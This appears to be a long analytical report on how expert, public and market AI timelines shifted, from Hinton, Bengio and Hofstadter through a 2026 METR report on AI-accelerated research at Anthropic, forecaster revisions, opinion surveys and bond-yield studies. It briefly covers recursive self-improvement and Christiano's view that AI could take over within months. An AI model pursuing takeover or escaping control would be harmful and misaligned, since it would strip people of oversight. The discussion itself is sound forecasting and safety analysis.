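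### Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter

In 2023 several famous researchers tried to explain what had changed their minds, something surveys can't show for a particular person. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's language models, left Google that spring to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told The New York Times that he had thought AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away", and no longer thought so. Soon afterwards he estimated 5 to 20 years, without much confidence.

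As part of his explanation, he recalled in several interviews that he had seen PaLM explain why a joke was funny, which he had long regarded as a sign of real understanding. Google announced PaLM in April 2022, so this evidence predates ChatGPT.

Hinton had been studying computers that would work more like the brain, using little power, and came to think that ordinary digital computers had a decisive advantage. Identical copies of a digital network can each learn from different data, then share what they learned by averaging the changes to their connections. People can share knowledge only through language, which is far slower. He also pointed out that the brain has about 100 trillion connections and large language models have perhaps one trillion, yet GPT-4 knew far more facts than any person. He inferred that the algorithm used to train it might be better than whatever the brain uses.

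The sharing argument is as sound now as it was in 1990. It is a reason to think that digital minds would eventually overtake ours, but it gives little indication of when. The comparison of connections bears more directly on timelines, because if the learning algorithm is already better than the brain's, no breakthrough is needed. An obvious weakness of the comparison is that language models read thousands of times more text than a person does in a lifetime, so they may store more per connection while learning much less from each example. AI Impacts had asked about this kind of efficiency in its question about training a Go program on as few games as a human player.

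Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, signed the letter calling for a pause. In April 2023 he wrote that he probably would not have signed it a year earlier. Systems that could pass for a person in conversation had arrived much sooner than he expected. That July he told the US Senate that human-level AI, which he had thought was decades or even centuries away, could arrive within two decades and possibly within a few years. He has kept to this view, saying in a later talk that "it might be just in a few years", as quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

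Bengio drew on his own research, as well as the fluency of chatbots, when he shortened his estimate from centuries to years. Since 2019 he had argued that neural networks were good at fast, intuitive judgements but poor at slow, deliberate reasoning. Language models convinced him that the intuitive part was further along than he had realised. If deliberate reasoning was the main thing still missing, and many able people were already working on it, a few years might be enough. His estimate therefore depended on his having correctly identified what was missing, and in 1997 McCarthy, who was equally well informed, had listed quite different things.

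Hofstadter's change of opinion was the most surprising, given how firmly he had dismissed Deep Blue. Shortly before it, in June 2022, he wrote in *The Economist* about nonsensical questions that he and a colleague, David Bender, had asked GPT-3. When asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, the model gave a time of about eighteen and a half hours. Hofstadter concluded that it had no idea what it was talking about and was unaware of this.

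A year later, he told the game designer Amy Jo Kim in an interview that his core beliefs were collapsing and that he expected machines to eclipse humanity soon, although he gave no firm date. He listed things he had thought computers couldn't do, beginning with Deep Blue's defeat of Kasparov and continuing through Go and translation to chatbots that answered difficult questions and wrote poetry.

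In 1996 he denied that a machine's success at chess had anything to do with intelligence, but by 2023 he counted it as the first of several warnings. Perhaps a milestone that seems unimportant by itself can come to matter once others follow, and a survey taken a few months after the event would miss this. But Deep Blue may also have contributed nothing to his change of mind, and he may have come to see it as a warning only after chatbots had convinced him.

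Hofstadter also gave a theoretical reason. He had spent his career arguing that thought depends on loops, in which a mind represents and acts on itself, but a language model calculates each word by passing through its network's layers in one direction only. He had not believed that a one-way network could produce anything resembling thought. When one apparently did, he concluded that the human mind might be less complicated than he had supposed. That is a good reason to shorten a timeline, because he had expected a very distant date largely on the grounds that the mind was so complicated.

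Douglas Hofstadter was still critical of what the chatbots wrote. In *The Atlantic* in July 2023, he discussed an essay that GPT-4 had written in his voice, explaining why he had written *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He found it vague, full of clichés and nothing like his own writing.

All three accounts combine an observation with an argument, and the argument explains most of the shift in their timelines from decades to years. The examples are also not a representative sample, because people sought out these men for having changed their minds. LeCun knew the same systems as well as Hinton and Bengio did, but he thought that a model trained on text alone could not learn how the physical world works. Throughout 2023 he kept saying that human-level AI was not close and would need different methods.

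## METR's report on the speed of AI research at Anthropic, November 2026

On November 5, 2026, METR published a report estimating that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from using AI to do the research. This was a measurement, whereas in the earlier cases people reacted to a match or a product they could see for themselves. If AI speeds up the work of building better AI, progress could feed on itself, a process known as *recursive self-improvement*. The speed of AI research therefore bears much more directly on timelines than a win at Go does.

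### What METR measured

Four METR researchers worked with Anthropic's data and staff from August 12 to October 29. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes their list of what they could see, which includes test scores for unreleased models, figures on the computing power used for training, internal staff surveys and about 15 interviews. In exchange, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material.

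METR based its central figure on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. It estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement allowed for a wider range, and its researchers said they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

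Much of the evidence for a lasting acceleration, rather than a one-off jump, comes from scores for models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. In the spring, Anthropic had fitted a trend of about 13.6 index points a year to its models up to Claude Opus 4.6. Its Mythos Preview model scored 5.8 points above that line, about five months of progress at that rate, but the later Opus 4.7 was only about one point above it. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change of speed. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR also had scores for three unreleased models, which Anthropic finished training between July and October. Including new unreleased models raised the estimate from 1.7, which Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model, to 1.9.

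METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff said that AI mostly assisted researchers and rarely made contributions on its own. METR saw no serious bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

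METR listed reasons its estimate could be too high or too low. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the report's opening, gives three reasons it may be too high: METR may have given too little weight to causes other than AI, the index consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The estimate may be too low because some growth rates had risen again recently, further automation could add to the speed, and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

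METR's staff also changed their minds. They had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because discoveries tend to get harder to make and progress depends partly on computing power. After seeing the internal evidence, most of those on the project believed the figure of about two, though they still disagreed among themselves. This is a fairly clean example of experts updating on evidence, but almost nobody else can check whether the evidence justified the change.

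### Twelve times as productive

The report's most dramatic figure, and the one METR trusted least, came from informal Slack polls in which Anthropic employees used emoji to show how much the latest model sped up their own work. The average in October was about 12 times, double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR rated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little effort, and because speeding up one employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

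In May, METR (2026) had reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report's staff survey provided little evidence, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. In its own survey that month, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately, because someone can finish tasks much faster without producing much more of what their team wants.

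A calculation that METR (2026) published in July shows how far code output can outpace research. Anthropic's contributors were producing eight times as much code as before. When coding gets faster, researchers do more of it, so eight times the code doesn't mean eight times the research. METR related the two with the formula *M* = *g*^σ / *U*^(σ−1), where *M* is the increase in code, *g* is the speed-up per hour of coding, *U* is the researcher's overall speed-up, and σ is how easily coding can substitute for other work. If σ is 1, *M* equals *g*, and *U* is 8 raised to the share of the job that was originally coding. For someone who spent half their time coding, that gives √8, or about 2.8. Setting σ to ½ or 2 changes the answer only to 2.7 or 2.9. These estimates assume that the extra code is as useful as the old code, and would be lower if it were less useful.

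Someone who read only the figure of 12 would probably have changed their views far too much. But METR's estimate of 1.9 came from the models' scores, not from the polls. The polls matter mainly for explaining what caused the acceleration.

### Forecasts from April 2025 to August 2026

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, provides the best record of timelines before and after the report, because it publishes dated forecasts with reasons. Daniel Kokotajlo founded it after leaving OpenAI in 2024. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he had earlier written an imagined history of the next few years of AI that turned out to be basically reasonable, and his colleague Eli Lifland is a superforecaster who ranked first in a forecasting programme run by the research organisation RAND.

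In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and superintelligence follows within about a year. It described one path in detail, and its dates were not the group's median forecasts. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was already 2028 at publication, and Lifland's was later.

| Published | Ability | Forecast | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
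| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | March 2027, in the scenario | |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo), early 2032 (Lifland) | A new model |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) | New data, a revised yardstick and a lower requirement |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Slightly earlier | New methods |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 (all the authors) | METR's report |

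The later dates of December 2025 came largely from a change in method rather than from disappointing AI progress. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reported that the group's new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous one, in significant part because it expected AI to speed up research less before that point. The target also changed, from the scenario's superhuman coder to the similar but not identical *Automated Coder*, which exists when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Observed progress played some part too, since Kokotajlo had remarked in late 2025 that events were running somewhat slower than in the scenario.

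In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) gave four reasons for moving the dates earlier again in April. One was purely new data, from Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Another was a switch to the revised version of METR's task-length chart. The forecasters also cut their estimate of the time it takes for task length to double, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland, because of the new models, the revised chart and a reanalysis of old results.

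The fourth reason was Kokotajlo's judgement of what an Automated Coder must be able to do. He had thought it would need to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person three years, but Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he lowered this to one year. A threefold cut removes log₂ 3, or about 1.6, doublings. At four months each, that is about six months, or roughly a third of his total shift of a year and a half. The reduction would be smaller if doublings get quicker over time, as the group's model allows. The release of Opus 4.6 therefore affected his timeline by changing his idea of what was required as well as his estimate of how fast AI was advancing.

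Kokotajlo (2026) also said that events had been moving about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*. At that pace, the 23 months the scenario allowed from publication to the superhuman coder become about 35, which puts the superhuman coder in March 2028. He and his colleagues considered this pace close to on track. A critic could just as well have called it evidence that the scenario was too fast without changing the projected date.

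In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed their method again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, but this time the change shortened their timelines only slightly. They had become unhappy relying on METR's chart, because nobody knows what length of task corresponds to automating all coding, or whether any finite length does. They now preferred to extrapolate *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at the leading companies. They first subtract one from it, because an uplift of one means no help. If the remainder doubles at a steady pace, an uplift of 1.5 becomes 2, then 3, then 5.

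### The revision of November 10

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a *Superhuman AI Researcher* would likely arrive in 2027. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest among them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. If "likely" means a better than even chance, his median moved at least a year earlier in twelve weeks, and his expected wait fell from about 28 months to 14 or less. The researchers in the AI Impacts surveys took 14 months, during which ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released, to shorten their expected wait for HLMI by about a third.

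The authors named METR's report as their main reason. They concluded that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, based on METR's figure of a doubled pace and its guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. This follows if the causes multiply, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74. They calculated that this speed-up was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The previous December, they had pushed their dates back because they no longer expected a large speed-up before full automation. METR's report mattered so much to them because it described such a speed-up.

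METR's calculation starts from the middle of a very wide range. If Anthropic's pace had risen by a factor of only 1.3, the same 80% share would give an AI speed-up of 1.23. If it had tripled, the speed-up would be 2.4. METR also warned that it had published quickly and might have made modelling errors, though it doubted that any would undermine the main conclusions.

The forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a slowdown in September, while METR's researchers were still at the company. A reader who thinks a slowdown has a fair chance therefore has reason to expect a later date than the report's headline forecast, even if the report is right about the technology.

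### Christiano and Patel

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who now sits on OpenAI's board, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2023 that there was a 15% chance by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040 of AI capable of building a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures most of a star's energy. In November 2026 he gave the Hinton lectures, a series of three public talks, and spoke to Patel again. According to thezvi's summary of that conversation, Christiano expected very rapid progress very soon, thought AI could take over within six to twelve months, and called for a pause. Mother Jones quotes him as seeing a "reasonable chance" that a disaster within six months would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government.

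His timeline has clearly become shorter, but it is hard to say by how much, because in 2023 he gave probabilities for an ability and in 2026 he described a danger. A "reasonable chance" might mean 5% or 30%. Someone can also become more worried about the next six months without much changing the year by which they put the probability at 50%, if the earliest and most dangerous possibilities are the ones that now seem more likely to them.

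In a June 2025 essay, Patel argued that AGI was not imminent because language models couldn't learn on the job, and he gave even odds that AI would learn as easily as a human white-collar worker by 2032. He now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to thezvi. Superintelligence is a more demanding threshold, so his timeline must have shortened by more than two years. Some of that change may have happened before the report, because his earlier estimate was 17 months old by then.

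These revisions aren't independent. Patel had just interviewed Christiano at length. Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which began inside an organisation he had founded. Cotra has said that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. A community this small can share good information quickly, but three alarmed forecasts from it are much weaker evidence than three from people who formed their views separately.

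### Whether the report was news

Mowshowitz changed his own views only slightly after the report and complained that people were catching up on old evidence. The public record partly supports his complaint. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had already claimed that Claude models could match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, though they were still much worse at choosing which goals to pursue. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* covered Anthropic's September announcement that Claude could complete most of a task with human oversight in 26% of the company's measured AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The documentation for Opus 5.5, published six weeks before METR's report, put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more, and the Haiku 5.5 figure of 1.7 also predated the report.

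The increase from 1.7 to 1.9 is small and well within the error of either estimate. METR mostly added credibility. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so investors and forecasters had grounds to discount its claims about its own products. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that AI companies give it access and free use of their models. METR had also expected to find less acceleration. Anyone who had deliberately discounted Anthropic's claims could reasonably wait for such a check before updating. KSL also reports that METR found Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, so outsiders who relied on that report had been using figures that were too low.

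The AI Futures Project's previous forecast dates from August 16, before the September announcement, so some of its November shift may reflect news from September and October. If the project had published an update on November 4, we could tell how much of the shift was due to METR's report.

Mowshowitz also thinks some people have overreacted by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Even with no slowdown, he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. So he agrees with the forecasters about the direction, and his forecast differs from theirs much less than his tone suggests.

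### Tadepalli's objections

Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, then partly retracted it on November 22 in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli 2026). His first objection is that METR studied only how much AI speeds up AI research. The AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance that *top-expert-dominating AI*, which matches the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, will exist by the end of 2027. Getting from a Superhuman AI Researcher to that level may require data from fields outside AI research, which could take years to collect. People with long timelines often hold this view, and Tadepalli is right that nothing METR found should change their minds about it.

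The forecasts depend heavily on this step. Suppose a Superhuman AI Researcher has to come first and is certain to arrive in 2027. Even then, a 35% chance of top-expert-dominating AI by December requires at least a 35% chance that it follows within the same year, and the 65% forecast requires at least 65%. METR's report can still raise the probability of superintelligence in 2027 for someone who doubts this step. If she thinks the step has a 20% chance of happening that quickly, and the report raises her probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher early in 2027 from 10% to 40%, her probability of both goes from 2% to 8%. Tadepalli's objection is still a good reason to end up far below 35%.

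Tadepalli's second objection is that METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models, but not in the computing power used for experiments. He thinks experimental compute must have grown faster than usual, because a company whose researchers have become more productive would be foolish not to give them more machines. He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, to calculate that doubling experimental compute relative to its trend would speed up progress by a factor of 1.24. He expects the extra compute to be roughly as important as AI's help to researchers.

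On his own figures, experimental compute would need to be about 2.8 times its trend to account for half of the acceleration. A doubling gives a factor of 1.24, which is about a third of an acceleration of 1.9 if the causes multiply. That would still make METR's guess of 80% too high, since it would leave at most two thirds for AI. The AI speed-up would then be about 1.5 instead of 1.7, which is still considerable but less than the AI Futures Project assumed. If Anthropic bought more machines because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI is also indirectly responsible for the progress that came from the extra compute. The distinction still matters for a forecast, because a company can't keep doubling its supply of chips as easily as it can run a better model.

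Anthropic could largely settle this by publishing how its experimental compute grew. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the work. He defended withholding the causes, saying they are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, and promised a report with the company's own analysis. Cotra agreed with the critics that the debate needs far more and better concrete evidence.

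Tadepalli also doubts that AI has made individual researchers as productive as they claim. In his explainer, he had assumed that AI made each researcher's own work seven times faster, which in Greenblatt's model speeds up overall progress about 1.6 times. He later calculated that a company with such a speed-up would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about a similar trade, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only 1.3 times for each researcher and 1.10 to 1.12 times for progress overall. In April, Greenblatt had similarly guessed in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that AI made individual researchers about 1.55 times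 as productive, rather than the claimed 4 times.

People probably answer more carefully when they have to give something up than when they respond to an emoji poll. Tadepalli also suspects a framing effect, because someone who says they are 12 times as productive might not say they are 1,100% more productive. The OpenAI question concerns a different company and compares the latest AI with GPT-5.2, which was already useful, so it doesn't measure any help researchers got from earlier models. That baseline still works fairly well here, because the acceleration to be explained began only in October 2025.

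Tadepalli's figures, if they are right, do not explain all of the acceleration METR measured. Multiplying 1.12 for AI's help by 1.24 for doubled experimental compute gives 1.39, which is below the bottom of METR's confidence interval for the index. AI could be helping more than the OpenAI survey suggests, as Tadepalli expects, or METR may have overestimated the acceleration for one of the reasons it listed, such as an index that favours easily checked tasks. His objections cast much more doubt on whether AI caused the acceleration than on whether it happened.

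He adds that Google DeepMind's public models have caught up with its rivals', although its published results on research automation look less impressive than what METR describes at Anthropic. If AI's help with research were decisive, the company getting the most help should have pulled ahead. This evidence is suggestive but not strong, because the gap that matters is between unreleased models, which nobody outside the companies can see.

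Finally, Tadepalli finds it suspicious that people's updates are so asymmetric. The AI Futures Project is a partial exception, since its dates moved later in 2025 before they moved earlier in 2026. But the move later came mostly from rebuilding a model, while new results from AI systems drove much of the move earlier. Tadepalli's own opinion moved both ways within three weeks, and a survey taken in the week after METR's report would have counted him as someone the report had convinced.

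## What demonstrations do to public opinion, markets and officials

Most people who watched Watson on television or tried ChatGPT don't forecast AI professionally, and many probably had no timeline to revise. A demonstration could still change what they think AI can do now, when they expect much more capable systems, or what they want governments to do. These views can change separately. For example, someone who finds that a chatbot writes a difficult email better than she expected may want less regulation because the tool was useful, but still have no opinion about what AI will be able to do in 2040. So a poll that finds more worry about AI, or more support for banning it, doesn't show that people expect advanced AI sooner.

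### Newspaper coverage since 1986

The longest record covering both Deep Blue and Watson is of news coverage. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) searched every New York Times article from January 1986 to mid-2016, more than three million, for paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". They found about 8,000 and paid three people to read each one. The readers judged whether the paragraph was about AI and how optimistic it was, and marked which hopes or fears from a list it expressed, such as better health care or humans losing control of AI. The readers agreed 97% of the time on relevance but only 70% of the time on whether a paragraph was optimistic or pessimistic, so the trends in mood are less reliable than the trends in volume.

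The share of articles that discussed AI fell from 1987 to a low in 1995, then rose steeply from late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period. The share of AI articles that expressed fear of losing control more than tripled between the 1980s and recent years. Complaints about slow progress were most common in 1988.

Fast and Horvitz don't identify either 1997 or 2011 as a turning point. Chess was one of the keywords most closely associated with AI articles in the late 1990s, so Deep Blue influenced which topics journalists covered when writing about AI. Watson appears only in an example, a 2013 article about medical diagnosis. The steep rise in coverage began more than a year before Watson's match. Fast and Horvitz call its cause unclear, but they mention the revival of neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting where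 AI scientists discussed the long-term future of their field. If that story contributed, a meeting of experts helped increase coverage, which the two matches apparently did not do. Yearly totals could hide a burst of articles lasting a few weeks, but they should show a lasting increase.

None of the listed hopes and fears concerned dates, so the study can't show whether even the journalists changed their timelines. Its evidence about readers is only indirect. Fast and Horvitz checked one trend against Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015 and found that the fear of losing control had grown there too.

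The US National Science Foundation asked Americans eight times between 1983 and 2003 whether computers and factory automation would create more jobs than they eliminated. This question has a similar limitation. *Trend across time*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, points out that it didn't specify when this would happen. Someone who became gloomier about jobs after Deep Blue might have expected job losses to come sooner, or just expected more of them. GovAI later updated the question to mention AI and randomly gave respondents one of four versions to address the missing time frame.

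### The American public before and after ChatGPT

The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit that studies attitudes toward animals and AI, began a repeated survey a year before ChatGPT's release. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports that the institute surveyed 1,232 American adults in November and December 2021 and 1,169 others in April and May 2023. Both samples matched the adult population on age, sex, ethnicity, income and education. Another 1,099 people answered a supplementary survey with mostly different questions between May and July 2023.

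The timeline question asked people to guess how many years it would be before robots or AIs were *sentient*, which the survey defined as having the capacity for positive and negative experiences. In 2023, 20% said that some AI was already sentient and 10% said it never would be. The median answer among those who expected it in the future was five years. Sentience Institute's *Public opinion on AI safety* lists among its headline findings that people expected sentient AI sooner than in the previous survey. But the timeline question was the only one whose wording changed between the two surveys, and Anthis and colleagues advise caution about the comparison.

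The new wording may well explain part of the shift. The share of people saying that AI was already sentient changed significantly on the reworded question, but answers did not change significantly on another question that asked, in the same words both times, whether any existing AI was sentient. However, people gave a higher probability in 2023 that AI would be sentient within 100 years, with a mean of 64%, and the wording of that question had stayed the same. Expectations therefore probably rose, but answers about the next century give little indication of whether people expected sentient AI in five years or fifty.

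Sentience is also different from ability, since a machine could do every job without feeling anything. In the supplementary survey, which covered ability more directly, the median respondent expected AGI in two years and both human-level AI and superintelligence in five. AI researchers surveyed a few months later gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. The public's dates are hard to take literally, because most people who use these terms treat AGI and human-level AI as roughly the same thing, and hardly anyone expects superintelligence as early as human-level AI. Respondents probably meant only that they expected each of these soon.

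Questions with unchanged wording give a clearer picture of what happened to other opinions.

| Question | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| How far AI can think analytically, from 0 to 100 | 62.7 | 67.1 |
| How far AI has feelings, from 0 to 100 | 33.7 | 36.5 |
| AI may harm future generations | 69.2% | 74.7% |
| AI may harm me personally | 50.7% | 58.7% |
| Support for a ban on developing sentient AI | 57.7% | 61.5% |

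The changes are modest for a period in which AI went from a specialist subject to a daily news story. The 4.4-point rise for analytical thinking is about a sixth of a standard deviation, based on the standard errors Anthis and colleagues report. Fear of personal harm rose more, by eight percentage points. The changes can't all be attributed to ChatGPT, because the two surveys sampled different people and the months between them also included a Google engineer's widely reported claim that the company's chatbot was sentient and the open letter calling for a pause.

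Support for a ban rose by less than four points from 57.7% in 2021, and the increase narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for testing many questions. In the supplementary survey, only weeks later, support for the same ban was 69.5%. The gap between the two 2023 surveys was twice the rise since 2021, possibly because the supplementary survey asked more about dangers. Comparing 57.7% with 69.5% would therefore suggest a dramatic effect of ChatGPT that may have come mainly from the surrounding questions. The majority support for a ban before ChatGPT existed also surprised the forecasters whom the institute had asked to predict the results, and whose median guess was 24.4%.

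In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The public's median answer was 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. Three years earlier, Americans had expected AI with all the abilities of a human by about 2028. The samples differed, but the public can hardly have become so much more sceptical during three years of rapid progress. People apparently think quite differently when asked a vague question about human-level AI than when asked a precise one about programming.

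The same respondents expected the task length to rise from an hour and a half in April to three hours by the end of the year, almost as large an increase as experts expected. If it kept doubling about every eight months, it would reach eight hours around the end of 2027, ten years earlier than the public expected. The experts also expected progress to slow after 2026, but by much less. So people can accept that AI is improving quickly this year without expecting that pace to continue.

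People can expect impressive AI without expecting it to change the economy much. Mittal, Ceppas de Castro and colleagues (2026) asked academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the general public about the American economy. The median member of every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, but annual economic growth of only around 2.5%.

### Experiments with users and readers

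An experiment that randomly chooses who sees a demonstration can separate its effect from that of other news, which surveys before and after an event can't do. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, ran something close to such an experiment in July 2023. They recruited 1,041 working-age people in Britain who had ChatGPT accounts and asked them to do three office tasks: improve an email about a workplace dispute, judge how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answer questions about a difficult passage. They encouraged 504 of them to use ChatGPT and told the remaining 537 not to.

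Haslberger and colleagues had predicted that using ChatGPT would make people more afraid for their jobs and more negative about AI. Users were no more worried about their jobs than the control group, and they were more likely to consider AI beneficial, less likely to see it as a threat to humanity, and less supportive of government limits on it. They also placed themselves further to the left and were more supportive of progressive social policies. The researchers suggest that users expected to benefit personally but thought that other people might lose out and would need help. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers developed it after their first predictions had failed.

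The participants answered these questions in the same session, which took a median of 28 minutes, so the experiment didn't test whether the effects lasted. Most had presumably tried ChatGPT before, since they had accounts, so the experiment probably measured the effect of additional use. A first encounter could have a larger effect.

The British results also make it less likely that people's own use of ChatGPT caused the rise in American worry between 2021 and 2023. If using it makes people less inclined to see AI as a threat, the additional worry probably came from what they read and heard about it. The two studies covered different countries and questions, so this conclusion is tentative.

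Other experiments gave people information about AI without letting them try it. Haslberger and colleagues describe one by Gallego and colleagues in which reading about the risks of new technology increased support for slowing it down, but not for compensating the workers it harms. In a series of studies by Baobao Zhang, information about automation changed people's factual beliefs but not the policies they wanted.

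Zhang and Anil Menon later tested the effect of timelines directly, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). In March 2024 they randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in a wide range of professions, from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth read nothing about dates. Everyone then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's, and said how worried they were and which policies they supported.

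The dates people read had little effect on their own estimates, and their views on retraining programmes and a universal basic income hardly changed. Only the group that read about 2060 became significantly more worried about losing jobs than the group that read no date. The researchers suggest that people found 2060 more believable. If so, telling people that AI will arrive in two years may persuade them less than telling them it will arrive in 36.

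With about 610 people in each group, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference of at least a sixth of a standard deviation between any two groups. It could have missed a smaller effect, but reading a few paragraphs quoting experts clearly didn't change people's timelines much. Menon and Zhang tested the effect of a prediction, though, which people can dismiss more easily than something they have just watched a machine do. To find out whether demonstrations change public timelines, researchers would have to combine the two designs by letting some people use an unfamiliar system and then asking everyone for their timelines.

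Support for government action may not depend much on knowledge of AI. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and recorded whether they signed online petitions. Respondents knew little about AI and automation, but most were pessimistic about the effect on jobs and many wanted the government to act.

### Bond yields around model releases

Investors have more reason than survey respondents to forecast carefully, because they lose money when they are wrong. Economists have therefore looked for investors' beliefs about AI in government bond prices. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied *yields*, the annual return that a bond pays at its current price. Yields should rise if investors expect AI either to make everyone much richer in twenty years or to kill everyone, because both beliefs give them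 less reason to save now and the government must offer a higher return to attract them. Greater uncertainty about future income should lower yields, because people save more as a precaution.

The latest version of the study covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. Yields on US Treasury bonds fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. To test whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random trading dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases, and counted how often yields changed as much around those dates. The p-value was 0.039 over a window from 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after, corrected for the many kinds of bond tested. It was 0.132 over a window twice as long, which isn't statistically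 significant.

They then divided the releases by whether the forecast date for the first general AI system on Metaculus, a forecasting website, moved earlier (17 releases) or later (13 releases) around the time of release. Yields fell clearly around releases in the first group and did not change significantly around those in the second. In the shorter window, the more the Metaculus date moved earlier, the more long-term yields tended to fall. This relationship disappeared in the longer window.

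The fall in yields is hard to read as a forecast. In the study's simplest model, the average release led investors either to lower their expectations of economic growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or to lower their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (human extinction, or such abundance that money no longer matters) by 0.098 points. Thirty releases of that size would lower the yearly chance by almost three points, so investors would need to have started in 2022 with an estimate of at least 3% a year, or about 60% over thirty years. Hardly anyone who trades bonds can have believed that. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, had already called the cumulative size of the effect in an earlier version of the study a puzzle.

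Andrews and Farboodi also found that changing beliefs about extinction or limitless abundance can't be the whole explanation. Either outcome would make an ordinary Treasury bond and an inflation-protected one equally worthless, so news about its probability should change both prices by the same proportion. But at longer maturities, the ordinary bonds gained more, which suggests that investors also expected lower inflation.

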